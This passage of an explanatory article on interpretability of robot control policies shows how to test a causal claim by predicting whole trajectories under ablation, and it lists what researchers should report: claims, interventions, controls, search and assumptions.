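A prediction of a whole path has to be detailed enough to fail. Take the hand that lowers itself by a tenth of the encoded distance to a bowl at each step. If a component encodes that distance, replacing it with its usual average of 10 cm should make the hand descend by exactly 1 cm per step from any height. A rival explanation is that the ablation just halves the hand's speed. From a new start at 30 cm, the two predict:

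| Step | Distance encoding replaced by its average | Speed halved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 cm | 18.0 cm |
| 25 | 5 cm | 8.3 cm |
| 30 | 0 cm (contact) | 6.4 cm |

The researcher compares each prediction's average error with that of a simple baseline, such as the average path of ablated runs from other starting states. The comparison should stop at the point where repeated runs of the same policy diverge. An explanation that beats the baseline from many new starting states has passed a hard test, even if it leaves out parts of the network.

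The grade needed depends on the decision. Grade 2 may be enough to choose components for further study, but a claim that a robot will stay safe with different loads needs grade 5 for at least those loads.

### What to report

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes letter grades for claims and a tool in which a language model checks a written explanation for the required evidence. Such a tool can find a missing control, but not a badly run one. *Position* (2026), which audits ten interpretability papers, argues that researchers must also disclose the assumptions that link their evidence to a causal claim. For a closed-loop policy, a reader needs the following:

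- **The claim:** the component, its supposed role, the effect measured (one-step, windowed or whole-rollout) and a result that would have refuted the claim.
- **The setting:** the version of the policy, the environment and its dynamics, and how the researchers chose the start states.
- **The intervention:** the site, replacement value, strength, timing and duration, and what happened to the policy's memory afterwards.
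- **The comparison:** the number of pairs, the changes from success to failure and from failure to success, and the same counts for repeated runs of the intact policy.
- **The controls:** the results of random edits of equal size and of tasks that should not need the component.
- **The search:** how many components, layers and strengths the researchers tried, and whether they measured the final effect on new start states.
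- **The predictions:** what the researchers wrote down before each test, including the predictions that failed.
- **The assumptions:** for example, that the simulator restores states correctly or that the edited activations stay within their normal range.
- **The limits:** the tasks, disturbances and dynamics in which nobody has tested the claim.
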